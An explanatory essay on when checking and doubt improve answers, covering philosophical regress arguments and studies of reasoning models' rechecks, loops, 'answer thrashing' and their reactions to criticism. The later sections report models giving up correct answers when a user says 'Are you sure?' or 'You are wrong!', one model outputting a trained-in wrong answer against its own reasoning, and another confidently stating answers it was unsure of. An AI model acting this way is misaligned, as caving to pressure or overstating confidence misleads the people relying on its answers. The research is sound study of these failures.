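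The more serious danger is false confidence. An answer that has passed one check has about a 96% chance of being right. If it then passes an independent second check of the same quality, the chance rises to about 98%. If the second check misses the same errors as the first, the chance stays at 96%, but the checker may feel surer because she has approved the answer twice. Hume's mathematician was right to grow more confident when the learned world accepted his proof, provided its members didn't all tend to miss the same errors he did. Rechecking the proof himself gave him less reason for confidence. When a second check is worthwhile, it is usually better to do it differently, for example by adding a column of figures from bottom to top or asking someone who has not seen the first answer.

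### Deciding how long to deliberate

A person who works out whether a check is worthwhile has to decide whether that calculation is itself worth the effort. Economists face this problem when they describe people with limited time and brainpower. They often assume that such people use imperfect methods but choose the best one for their circumstances. This seems inconsistent, since finding the best method could be harder than solving the original problem. Assuming that people choose the best method for choosing a method doesn't help, because the same objection applies to that choice.

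Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argues that the assumption is consistent after all if one follows the regress far enough. He continues it transfinitely, adding a level that takes account of all of levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, and then more levels after that. The resulting model describes how all the person's options look to them, including every way of thinking further about those options. "Think for another hour" is one option among others. The person chooses whichever option seems best, which leaves nothing for a higher level to decide.

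In Lipman's model, deliberation ends when acting looks at least as good as every available way of thinking more. This is a reasonable account of what stopping involves, and it doesn't require the person to have found the best action. But the comparison depends on how the options seem to the person. Someone who always believes that one more check is worth the trouble will always check again, and this is consistent with the model. To criticize them, one has to look at what their checks achieve.

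Philip Trammell (2021) studies a different ascent. People can be unsure which theory of rational choice is correct, and also which theory is correct about how to act on that uncertainty, and so on upwards. One of Trammell's examples shows how the series can settle. An act is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. Someone gives equal credence to two ways of valuing it. The first takes the average of the possible values. The second is more cautious, and takes the midpoint between that average and the worst possible value. At the first level, these give 1/2 and 1/4. The person is now unsure which of those figures to use, so they apply both methods to the figures themselves, and continue:

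| Level | Average | Cautious method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.328 |
| Limit | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The disagreement shrinks at each level, much as the clerk's further doubts about her sum did, and both methods approach 1/3. The person never has to find out which theory is correct. If another act were certain to be worth exactly 1/3, the two acts would be equally good. A short proof can show this, but a long series of reconsiderations would not, because at every finite level one method ranks the first act higher and the other ranks it lower.

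Trammell proves that the series always settles in this way under certain conditions. The person must measure the value of acts on a single scale where the sizes of differences are meaningful, as they are for temperature. They may take only a finite number of theories seriously. Each theory must give an answer in every case, and small changes in its inputs must produce only small changes in its answer. The correct way of handling uncertainty must be the same at every level. Finally, when the theories disagree about an act's value, the person must place it strictly between the highest and lowest figures. If they extend the series transfinitely, as Lipman does, they can drop the requirements about small changes and about every level being the same.

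The requirement to compromise is the important one. Trammell calls a theory stubborn if it does not compromise, such as the theory that an act is only as good as its worst possible outcome. Consider an act with a 99% chance of being worth 1 and a 1% chance of being worth nothing. Suppose someone gives 99% credence to taking the average and 1% to the stubborn theory, at every level. The average is 0.99 at the first level, but the stubborn theory still values the act at 0, so the average is 0.99 × 0.99 at the second level and keeps falling. After about 917 levels it is below 0.0001. The person would then have to prefer a guaranteed 0.0001 to a 99% chance of 1, which is absurd. Quine and Peirce found the same shrinking product in Hume, where it arises for a similar reason, since a small doubt that never shrinks has the same effect at every level. If the person also gives some credence to a theory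 that considers only the best outcome, the two stubborn theories push the value in opposite directions and the series never settles.

Lipman and Trammell both show that an endless series of questions can have a definite answer. Lipman does this by counting further thought among the options, and Trammell by limiting how the theories can disagree. Neither result means that a person ought to work through the series, and nobody could complete a transfinite one. Trammell's result also rests on principles, such as the one about compromise, that a doubter could question too, and Trammell accepts that certainty about them may be rare. This is roughly what one would expect from Lasonen-Aarnio's argument. Some philosophers respond to the regress by holding that at least one principle applies to people whatever they think of it.

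### When checking makes people less sure

In the calculations so far, a check adds information, though sometimes the wrong kind. Psychologists have found that repeated checks can also change how a person's memory seems to them.

Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt (2003), in *Repeated checking causes memory distrust*, wanted to explain why people who compulsively check the stove become less certain that it is off. They had healthy volunteers turn the rings of a computer-animated gas stove on and off and then check them. The volunteers answered questions about which rings they had just checked, and rated how vivid and detailed their memory was and how much they trusted it. One group then repeated the routine many times with the stove, while the other did the same with a set of light bulbs. At the end, everyone did the stove once more and answered the questions again.

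The two groups remembered the last check with about equal accuracy, but those who had kept checking the stove reported a less vivid and detailed memory of it and trusted that memory less. The volunteers who had checked light bulbs showed no comparable loss, so general tiredness or boredom is unlikely to explain this. Van den Hout and Kindt suggest that as a routine becomes familiar, people pay less attention to how each ring looks and more to the general idea of checking the stove. They are left with a faint memory of the last check, and take the faintness as a sign that the memory is unreliable.

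Radomsky, Gilchrist and Dussault (2006) repeated the experiment with a real kitchen stove and again found that confidence, vividness and detail declined. All these participants were volunteers following instructions in a laboratory, where nothing would have happened if they had left a ring on. The experiments therefore show how repeated checking can weaken trust in memory, but not why some people begin to check compulsively. They also concern the memory of a routine action, so they don't show that someone who goes over a calculation several times will lose confidence in it.

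For routine actions, however, the finding affects what a person should conclude from feeling unsure. If repeated checking lowers confidence but not accuracy, people who have checked many times are right more often than they expect. By Roush's rule, a man who is only 60% sure his stove is off after checking it twenty times should raise his confidence, because people in his position are usually right. If he still wants more evidence, another look is a poor way to get it. He could photograph the knobs instead, since the photograph will be just as clear an hour later.

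## How language models behave when they recheck or are challenged

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word, based on the text so far. Developers train some models, called reasoning models, to write out their working before they answer. This working, or trace, often contains remarks such as "wait, let me check that". Researchers can count these checks and see whether the checks reveal mistakes, even without settling whether such remarks express anything like human doubt.

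Checks are much more likely to improve accuracy if a model questions its wrong answers more often than its right ones. Some researchers have tested whether models do this by reading the doubts in their working, and others by having someone question a model's answer.

### Rechecks that find nothing wrong

In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied four reasoning models with public weights: Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B, gpt-oss-20b and a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The models solved problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, and from two easier collections, AMC23 and MATH500. GPT-5, a stronger model, labelled every step of their written reasoning.

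A step counted as reflective only if the model commented on its own reasoning. Some reflective steps were rethinks, in which the model changed its approach. Others were rechecks, in which it checked a result it had already derived, for example by redoing a sum. GPT-5 also judged whether each recheck found an error or confirmed the earlier result.

Reflective steps, in which a model comments on its own reasoning, often made up a third or more of a trace. For Qwen3-8B, about 40–58% of the reflective steps were rechecks, and about 85–95% of the rechecks only confirmed what the model already had. All four models had the highest share of reflective steps on MATH500, where the problems are easier than those of AIME and the models were least likely to have gone wrong.

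A check that usually finds nothing can still be worth making, like a pilot's checks before take-off. To see what the rechecks contributed, Long and colleagues interrupted them in three of the models. A small program detected sentences that began a recheck and inserted a statement that the result needed no further checking. When it blocked every recheck, the traces became 11–13% shorter on average and accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points, so the few rechecks that found errors were doing some good.

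They then tried blocking only the rechecks that were likely to be useless. They collected about 10,000 rechecks from earlier traces and recorded whether each had corrected anything. When a model began a new recheck, the program looked up the 30 most similar past ones and blocked it if more than 80% of them had been unnecessary. This resembles Roush's rule because it relies on a record of results rather than on how sure the model sounds.

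| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy with selective blocking | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.95% | 81.43% | −8.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.91% | 83.48% | −8.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 66.66% | 65.78% | −7.75% |

These averages also include a fifth set of problems, OlympiadBench. The changes in accuracy are too small to mean much, especially as AIME has only thirty problems a year, but the models wrote noticeably less with little or no loss of accuracy. The abstract gives a larger reduction, of up to 20.3% of tokens, with accuracy maintained. In the detailed results, that figure comes from blocking every recheck by Qwen3-8B on MATH500, which lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. Selective blocking shortened the model's traces on the same problems by 16.8%, and accuracy rose by 1.4 points.

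The wording of the interruption also mattered. When the program inserted only "No need to check", a model might write "Wait, but let me check" and start again, sometimes several times. It was more likely to move on when the program inserted a statement that the matter was closed or a pointer to the next step. Whether a model rechecks therefore depends partly on the wording just before, which has no bearing on whether the result is correct.

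### Arguing past the right answer

Needless rechecks waste time and computing power, and further reasoning can also introduce errors. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, distinguish verbose overthinking, in which a model reaches the right answer and keeps it through a lot of unnecessary reasoning, from harmful overthinking, in which it reaches the right answer but ends with a wrong one. In one of their examples, a model correctly counted six missing bricks in a picture, then wrongly wrote that two were missing on the right-hand side and changed its total to five.

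To find out when a model first had the right answer, the researchers cut its reasoning trace after each line and added a sentence to the effect that the answer had just become clear. This forced the model to answer from its reasoning so far. The harmful overthinking rate is the share of all questions on which at least one of these early answers was right but the final answer was wrong. The researchers measured it for Qwen3 and InternS1 on AIME 2025 and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

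| Model and test | Right with no working | Right at the end | Right at some point | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

Written working greatly improved both models' results. But on a fifth to a third of the questions, they reached the right answer at some point and didn't give it as their final answer. Five models that work with both images and text did this less often on most tests, with rates from about 4% on simple diagrams to more than 20% on difficult visual mathematics.

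These figures probably overstate how often a model worked out the right answer and then abandoned it, because a forced answer can be a lucky guess. Ten independent guesses at a four-option GPQA question would include the right answer at least once with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Successive answers from one trace are far from independent, so luck must have a smaller effect than this, but it will still explain some early right answers. Caldarella and colleagues reply that, among the image-and-text models, harmful overthinking was about twice as common on questions with open answers (24%) as on multiple-choice questions (11%), where guessing is easier. Blind guesses would also rarely succeed on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. But the right number might have been one of several candidates in the model's reasoning, with no good reason yet to prefer it.

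Nobody can simply stop a model at its first right answer, because that would require knowing the answer already. A practical rule is to stop when the forced answer has stayed the same for several steps. Caldarella and colleagues tried this with the image-and-text models:

| When the model stops | Accuracy | Average steps | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| By itself | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
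| After 5 steps with the same answer | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
| After 2 steps with the same answer | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

The rule saved a lot of reasoning but made harmful overthinking more common. Models sometimes left a right answer, settled on a wrong one for a few steps, and would have recovered if they had not been stopped. So an answer that has stopped changing does not reliably show that the model has finished correcting itself.

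Caldarella and colleagues also had another model sort 4,842 harmful traces by the type of mistake that spoiled them. The tested models most often misread the image or made a logical error, and calculation errors were not the most common cause for any model on any test. In one trace, a model correctly answered that krill would decline if gulls disappeared from a food web. It then changed its answer to herring, although its explanation implied that herring would increase. In cases like this, the model gives up a sound answer because of a new mistake, not because of a flaw in its earlier reasoning.

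### Which signs of doubt go with wrong answers

If doubts in a reasoning trace were more common when the model was wrong, a reader could use them as a warning. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) looked for such warnings in 960 traces from Nemotron-4B, a small reasoning model that attempted each of the thirty AIME 2024 problems 32 times. They searched for hesitant phrases, such as "wait", "hmm" and "not sure", and for statements that the model was giving up an approach. They also counted how often it derived the same number three or more times.

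Longer traces were wrong much more often, and they also contain more hesitant phrases and repeated calculations simply because they are longer, so Lee and colleagues compared right and wrong traces of similar length. Hesitant phrases were about equally frequent in both, at roughly one in every 200 words. Repeated calculation was a much better sign that a trace was wrong. In the shortest fifth of the traces, wrong ones had 14.6 instances of it per 100 words and right ones had 4.9. In the next fifth, wrong ones had 9.9 and right ones had 5.2. The difference disappeared only in the longest fifth.

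The model also announced that it was abandoning its approach more than four times as often in wrong traces as in right ones. Part of that difference is because wrong traces are longer, so they have more room for such announcements, which are rare in any given stretch of text.

This model's answers were more likely to be wrong when it repeatedly recalculated the same figures. Its use of the word "wait" was almost no help in predicting errors. But the recalculation may not have caused the errors, since a model may recalculate because it is stuck on a difficult problem. Comparing traces of equal length doesn't rule this out, because the problems may still differ in difficulty.

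Lee and colleagues then used the answers that appear partway through a trace to train the model. Ordinary training of this kind gives one reward to a whole trace, so if the model finds the right answer and later abandons it, the training penalizes the steps that found the answer as much as those that abandoned it. Their method splits the trace wherever the model commits to an answer, then rewards the stretches that lead to a right answer and penalizes those that lead to a wrong one.

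Average accuracy on four sets of problems was 59.4%, compared with 58.1% under a standard training method. The model abandoned its approach 41% less often and used 14% fewer hesitant phrases, though its traces were just as long. Remarks that something contradicted an earlier result became 13% more common. Lee and colleagues interpret these remarks as the model catching its own mistakes, which would make them a more useful kind of doubt than hesitation. The evidence is mixed, because the remarks became more frequent on three of the four sets, but accuracy on one of those three, AIME 2025, fell from 50.3% to 47.5%.

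### Why some models repeat themselves

In extreme cases, a model never stops reconsidering and repeats the same passage until it reaches its length limit. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on AIME problems at different temperatures. They counted a trace as looping if the same run of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, and at zero a model always chooses the token it rates most probable.

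All the models looped at low temperatures. In one family, the smallest model looped in 76% of its attempts and the largest in 37%. Another small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30% of its attempts, while QwQ-32B, the larger model that wrote the traces it was trained on, looped in 4%. A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning.

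They describe two ways in which such errors can cause loops. The first arises when a step forward is hard to learn and going back is easy. Suppose that at a certain point the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and goes back to the beginning 30% of the time. The student has learned when to go back, but it can't tell which of five possible next steps is correct. It therefore divides the 70% among them:

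0.7 / 5 = 0.14

Going back is now the student's most probable choice, at 0.3, so at temperature zero it will go back every time it reaches this point, even though its teacher usually went forward. In one real trace, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to pair letters into words and calculate a probability. It began sensibly but then kept repeating that each word was a sorted pair of letters. When the teacher continued from the same point, it made progress.

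Second, a model tends to make the same mistake whenever it returns to a similar point. On another problem, the same student misapplied a rule about divisibility by 11 and reached a contradiction. It recognized the contradiction, which gave it good reason to doubt its result, and started over, but it made the same mistake and reached the same contradiction several times.

A model also becomes more likely to repeat a passage once it has appeared several times. Raising the temperature helps the model escape the loop because it sometimes chooses a less probable step. But the students still wrote longer traces than their teacher at high temperatures, so they were getting out of loops by chance and had not learned the correct next step.

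In Hume's regress, each doubt raises a new question, but the looping model returns to the same one. It needs a different approach to the problem more than it needs a principle for when to stop doubting.

### Answer thrashing

A stranger kind of indecision appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on that model's abilities and behaviour. In some traces from training, the model swung back and forth between two answers, which Anthropic calls answer thrashing. In the published example, the model had to find the area S of a triangle and had reached the equation

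−½S = −12

which gives S = 24. The model worked this out correctly several times, but each time it came to state the answer, it was liable to write 48. It remarked, "I keep writing 48 by accident", insisted in capital letters that the answer was 24, and suggested that a demon had possessed it. In the end it derived 24 once more and gave 48 as its final answer.

Anthropic often saw this behaviour on problems where the answer key used in training was wrong. For the triangle problem, the key gave 48 as the answer, so training had rewarded the model for writing 48. Anthropic also traced the "48" inside the model to a feature, a pattern of internal activity, that promotes writing "48" and was already active while the model was reading the problem. The model was therefore disposed to write 48 before it had calculated anything. This is good evidence for the explanation in this case because it does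 not depend on what the model wrote about itself.

Two months later, in its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic revised the explanation. It had also found thrashing in situations that need not involve a wrong answer key, such as when a model kept writing the wrong variable name in a program. Anthropic now suggests that a model can thrash when it has memorized a sequence of text, such as a wrong answer from training. It estimates that thrashing occurs in roughly one in 10,000 training transcripts, and about 70% less often in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6. The model usually recovers, though occasionally it gives up and returns something like an empty list. Anthropic does not expect much thrashing outside training.

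Answer thrashing differs from doubting a judgment for a reason, though it resembles self-doubt in that the model contradicts itself and writes that something is wrong. Someone who doubts for a reason has a consideration that bears on whether the judgment is sound. The altimeter reading, for example, gives the pilot a reason to distrust the fuel calculation. If the altimeter turns out to be broken, the pilot no longer has that reason and should drop the doubt. Nothing in the published trace gives the model a reason to distrust its calculation of 24. It gets the same result each time and keeps endorsing it, but can't reliably write it down.

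People have milder versions of this problem. In January, many of them write last year's date, notice the mistake and make it again a week later. They know what year it is but write the old one out of habit, so more evidence about the date wouldn't help.

A memorized answer could also cause real doubt. Suppose a student calculates 24 but remembers seeing 48 in the back of the textbook. Textbooks are usually right, so the memory is evidence against the calculation. The student can decide which to trust, perhaps by doing the sum another way. Training gave Opus 4.6 something like the textbook's answer without its source, so the model couldn't weigh the wrong answer key as testimony, even though the key changed what it tended to write.

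Thrashing is therefore poor evidence that a model is uncertain. Someone who saw only the alternating answers might conclude that the model found both about equally likely, but its written reasoning consistently supported one of them.

### When another adviser disagrees

Someone can also give the model reason to doubt its answer by contradicting it. Whether the model should change its answer depends on how confident it was and how reliable the other party is. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues controlled both factors.

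Researchers asked a model to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told it that another model had also answered the question, and stated that adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The adviser agreed, disagreed or offered no opinion, and the first model could keep or change its answer. The researchers had invented the adviser so that they could pair any advice with any stated accuracy.

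In half of the trials, the model could see its original answer when it decided. In the other half, the researchers replaced that answer with "xx". This would be hard to do with people, who remember what they have just said, but a language model has only the text it is given. The researchers calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options instead of asking it to rate its confidence.

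Their main experiments used Gemma 3 12B, with 2,000 questions in each of 36 combinations of conditions. Averaged over all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when that answer was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. When the first answer was visible and the adviser agreed or gave no opinion, the model never changed its answer.

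When the model can't see its first answer, a "change of mind" means only that it gave a different answer when asked again with the advice in view. Some of these changes come from randomness in choosing tokens. The published averages imply that when the answer was hidden and the adviser gave no opinion, the model changed its answer in about 12% of trials.

Seeing its own answer also raised the model's confidence in that answer by about 0.21, even when the adviser gave no opinion. This increase was a mistake, because the answer came from the model's own knowledge and added no new evidence about the city. But the model wasn't simply copying the answer it saw. In a separate test with easy questions about odd and even numbers, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real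 answer.

To judge how much opposing advice should matter, Kumaran and colleagues used Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for updating a credence on new evidence. Let *c* be the model's confidence in its first answer and *a* the adviser's accuracy. After the adviser disagrees, the model's confidence should be

*c*(1 − *a*) / [*c*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*)*a*]

If the model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%, so it should keep its answer. But when its first answer was hidden, the model reacted to opposing advice 2.58 times as strongly, on average, as it should have. That would take it from 80% down to about 37%, and it would switch. It hardly overreacted to agreement (a ratio of 1.10). When it could see its first answer, the ratio for opposing advice was still 2.0, even after allowing for the boost from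 seeing it.

The formula also says when to switch. The two options are equally probable when *c* equals *a*, so the model should change its answer only if the adviser is more accurate than it is confident. With its answer hidden, it gave way far more easily:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch if less confident than | Switched at least half the time if less confident than |
|---|---|---|
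| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

On a question with two options, an adviser who is right half the time is no better than a coin flip, so the model should ignore the adviser's disagreement. Yet the model usually switched to the adviser's answer unless it was more than 77% sure of its own.

The model therefore gave too much weight to its own answer when it could see it, and too much weight to disagreement. When it could see its answer and the adviser disagreed, these opposite errors partly cancelled out, and its final confidence was only about 0.09 too high on average. A researcher who had measured only this condition could have concluded that the model handled criticism fairly well.

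GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models, also changed their original answers less often when they could see them. GPT-4o also overreacted to opposing advice, but the researchers couldn't test o1-preview for this because they couldn't obtain its token probabilities. A small DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice at all.

### Being asked "Are you sure?"

People who question a chatbot rarely state their own accuracy. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) tested newer models with the blunter challenges that people actually use. They asked four models 200 questions in mathematics and reasoning, each with one correct answer. After the first answer, they replied only "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!", in separate conversations. They used both replies for every answer, right or wrong, so the replies didn't indicate which answers needed correcting.

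| Model | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Right answers lost / wrong ones repaired | Right after "You are wrong!" | Right answers lost / wrong ones repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 2 / 7 | 166 | 14 / 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 72 / 6 | 114 | 30 / 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 9 / 10 | 49 | 93 / 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 6 / 12 | 77 | 14 / 18 |

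GPT-5.2 abandoned more than half of its right answers when asked whether it was sure, and corrected only 6 of its 67 wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no net loss of right answers when asked the same question, but it gave up 93 of its 131 right answers when told flatly that it was wrong. GPT-5.2 did better when contradicted than when questioned, which is odd, since a contradiction is normally stronger evidence of a mistake than a question. Saadat and Nemzer conclude that different challenges trigger different conversational habits, and that no single estimate of confidence underlies the responses.

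Giving way to a challenge can be rational. Outside an experiment, people may say "You are wrong!" mostly when they have spotted a mistake, and a model can't tell that an experimenter is saying it every time. But the model could also work through the problem again. If a sound method gives the same answer, that is some reason to think the critic is mistaken, and the model can say so while inviting the critic to point out the error. An objection alone doesn't justify replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

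Saadat and Nemzer suspect that training is the cause. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer a polite admission of error to a firm defence. This fits Claude's collapse when contradicted, but it does not explain why GPT-5.2 held up better against a contradiction than against a question. The experiment compared finished models and did not vary their training, so it can't establish the cause.

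### Doubt that does not track error

In all these results, the models' doubt often failed to track their errors. Yet the evidence suggests that models have some idea when they are wrong. Kumaran and colleagues found that when one right and one wrong answer from Gemma 3 12B were picked at random, the model had been more confident in the right one 88% of the time. It was also more willing to change answers it was less sure of. Its confidence was therefore useful information about its mistakes, but it gave more weight to worthless advice.

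The confidence ratings that Saadat and Nemzer collected support the same conclusion. They asked each model to rate its confidence in its first answer from 1 to 100, counted the rating as positive if the answer was right and negative if it was wrong, and averaged the results over all 200 questions. GPT-5.2 scored 42.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 39.4. Rating every answer 100 would have given them 33 and 31, so they must have rated their wrong answers lower, on average, than their right ones. Yet both abandoned large numbers of right answers under one challenge or the other.

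Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 69.0, which Saadat and Nemzer take as a sign of good calibration. But a model with 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones would get the same score by stating a confidence of 100 every time, so the score gives no evidence that Gemini was less confident when it was wrong. When asked whether it was sure, Gemini corrected seven wrong answers and changed only two right answers to wrong ones. This is better evidence that its doubt tracks error, but nine changes are too few to establish that it does so reliably.

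Developers have released newer models since these experiments. Most of the work on rechecking and loops used fairly small open models, because researchers can read and interrupt their traces, and larger models may not recheck in the same way. The experiments with challenges covered more capable systems. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are newer than the models Kumaran and colleagues tested, still gave way far too easily. Gemini 3 Pro did much better, so not all recent models have this weakness.

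A model can also express too little doubt. In tests of a later model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

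## Whether an AI should drop an answer that its own self-assessment rejects

An AI system's self-assessment is its judgment about whether its own answer or reasoning is sound. If the system's doubts often fail to track its errors, a developer might try to give the more reliable doubts more influence by requiring the system to drop any answer that its self-assessment rejects. Agolli (2026) argues in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that this requirement can make a system worse at telling good reasoning from bad, even if its self-assessment is usually right.

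### A sound conclusion and a misleading warning

Agolli imagines an AI agent looking for security flaws in a software library. It traces how one function handles input from an untrusted user, and correctly infers that an attacker could use the function to run forbidden commands. Before the agent files its report, an evaluator with an excellent record reviews the investigation. The evaluator finds no specific mistake, but warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. This time the warning is misleading, but the agent cannot know this, so it has good reason to accept the warning in its self-assessment, and does. It still believes that the function is unsafe.

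Philosophers call this state epistemic akrasia, after the Greek word for weakness of will. A person is in this state when they believe something and also believe that they aren't justified in believing it. The obvious remedy is a rule that Agolli calls Self-Assessment Authority, under which an agent should give up any belief that its self-assessment finds unjustified. A developer could build in this rule as a veto that automatically withdraws any conclusion the self-assessment rejects.

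Even if akrasia is always irrational, it doesn't follow that an agent should drop any belief it criticizes, because it could also end the conflict by giving up the criticism. Philosophers disagree about which it should give up. Some, including Christensen, think the warning takes away the agent's justification for the belief, so it should give up the belief. Michael Titelbaum thinks nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires, so if the warning is misleading, the agent should give up the criticism. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks the agent may be justified in keeping both.

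### The case for always deferring

The best defence of the veto doesn't depend on settling that dispute. An agent that can't tell accurate warnings from misleading ones can either ignore every warning or drop its conclusion at every warning. Agolli compares these policies over 1,000 warnings from the evaluator, of which 900 are accurate, so the agent's reasoning was defective in 900 cases and sound in 100. Keeping a conclusion earns one point if the reasoning was sound and loses one if it was defective, while dropping a conclusion scores nothing. An agent that keeps everything scores 100 − 900 = −800, and one that drops everything scores 0.

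Dropping only the ill-founded conclusions would be better still, but agents may not be able to do this. Lasonen-Aarnio, from whom Agolli takes much of this defence, argues that people normally can't, because someone who gave way only to accurate warnings would have to be sensitive to mistakes she had failed to notice. If the same is true of AI agents, they should defer to their self-assessments.

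### How the defence can fail

Agolli thinks an AI agent might be sensitive to mistakes that its self-assessment misses. He distinguishes the information a system contains, which researchers could recover from its internal states, from the information it uses to decide whether to keep a conclusion. Some of the information it uses may be unavailable to its self-assessment. For example, an internal state might depend on whether each step of an inference succeeded, and might affect which conclusions the agent keeps without affecting its judgments about its own reasoning.

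Suppose such a signal is present in 95% of the well-founded cases and 5% of the ill-founded ones. An agent that keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present will keep 95 well-founded conclusions and 45 ill-founded ones, for a score of 50, which is higher than the score of an agent that always defers.

Agolli then gives the self-assessment some information of its own, the result of a fallible check on the inference. The 1,000 cases divide as follows:

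| Signal | Check | Well-founded | Ill-founded | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 | Agent keeps, self-assessment approves |
| Present | Unfavourable | 57 | 44 | Agent keeps, self-assessment rejects |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 | Agent drops, self-assessment approves |
| Absent | Unfavourable | 3 | 836 | Agent drops, self-assessment rejects |

The self-assessment is based only on the check. It approves the 60 conclusions for which the check is favourable, because 40 of them are well-founded, and rejects the other 940, because only 60 of them are. It is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. But a veto would change the outcome only in the 101 cases where the agent keeps a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. The veto would discard 44 ill-founded conclusions, but also 57 well-founded ones that the self-assessment wrongly rejects, and the agent's score would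 fall from 50 to 37.

Most of the self-assessment's good record comes from the 836 cases in which the agent would have dropped the conclusion anyway. The agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, and in those cases its reasoning was usually sound. The disputed cases therefore contain 57 of the self-assessment's 80 mistakes. A doctor who is right about 92% of her patients could likewise be wrong in most of the cases where a well-informed colleague disagrees with her.

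Agolli chose these figures to show that the result is possible. With the same scoring, keeping conclusions on the strength of a signal beats deferring only if

P(signal | well-founded) / P(signal | ill-founded) > (ill-founded cases) / (well-founded cases)

Here the right side is 900/100 = 9, and the signal's ratio is 19. If the signal were present in 75% of well-founded cases and 25% of ill-founded ones, its ratio would be only 3. The agent would then keep 75 good conclusions and 225 bad ones, score −150, and do better to defer. But if only six in ten warnings were accurate, a ratio above 1.5 would be enough, and the agent would score 300 − 150 = 150 points with the same weak signal. The agent therefore needs a more reliable signal when the evaluator's warnings are more often accurate.

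### What models' internal and stated confidence contain

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use their confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options. They measured its stated confidence by showing the model its own answer and asking how likely that answer was to be right. Then they asked the questions again and allowed the models to abstain.

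All four models abstained more often when their internal confidence was low. To test whether confidence was the cause, the researchers altered Gemma's internal activity as it answered. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed this activity towards a pattern typical of low confidence, and on 7.0% when they pushed it the other way. This supports Agolli's assumption that an internal signal can control which answers a model keeps.

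The internal signal was also more accurate. Internal confidence was higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one 63–75% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 53–60% for stated confidence and 50% for chance. The self-assessment therefore contained less information about errors than the internal signal the model used, although the two measures were moderately correlated. Stated confidence still helped to predict abstention after the researchers controlled for internal confidence, so the decision to keep an answer seems to draw on both.

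The signal in Agolli's example would score 95% on this test, and the weak one, present in 75% and 25% of cases, would score 75%. An agent with a graded signal could act only on the signal's highest values, but with one this weak, it would keep very few conclusions. These models' internal confidence therefore looks too weak to justify overruling an evaluator who is right nine times in ten, though it might justify overruling a poor one.

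A model's self-assessment is sometimes better informed than its answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and then judge its own answers. It approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, but more than four in five of the answers it rejected were wrong. When it was wrong, the probabilities it had given to the words of its answer didn't help predict whether it would notice. The researchers compare this to failing to recall a name but recognizing that the one you came up with is wrong. A model can compare a complete answer with the question only after it has produced that answer. Dropping the rejected answers would have been a good policy here, and when Gemma had a second attempt, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

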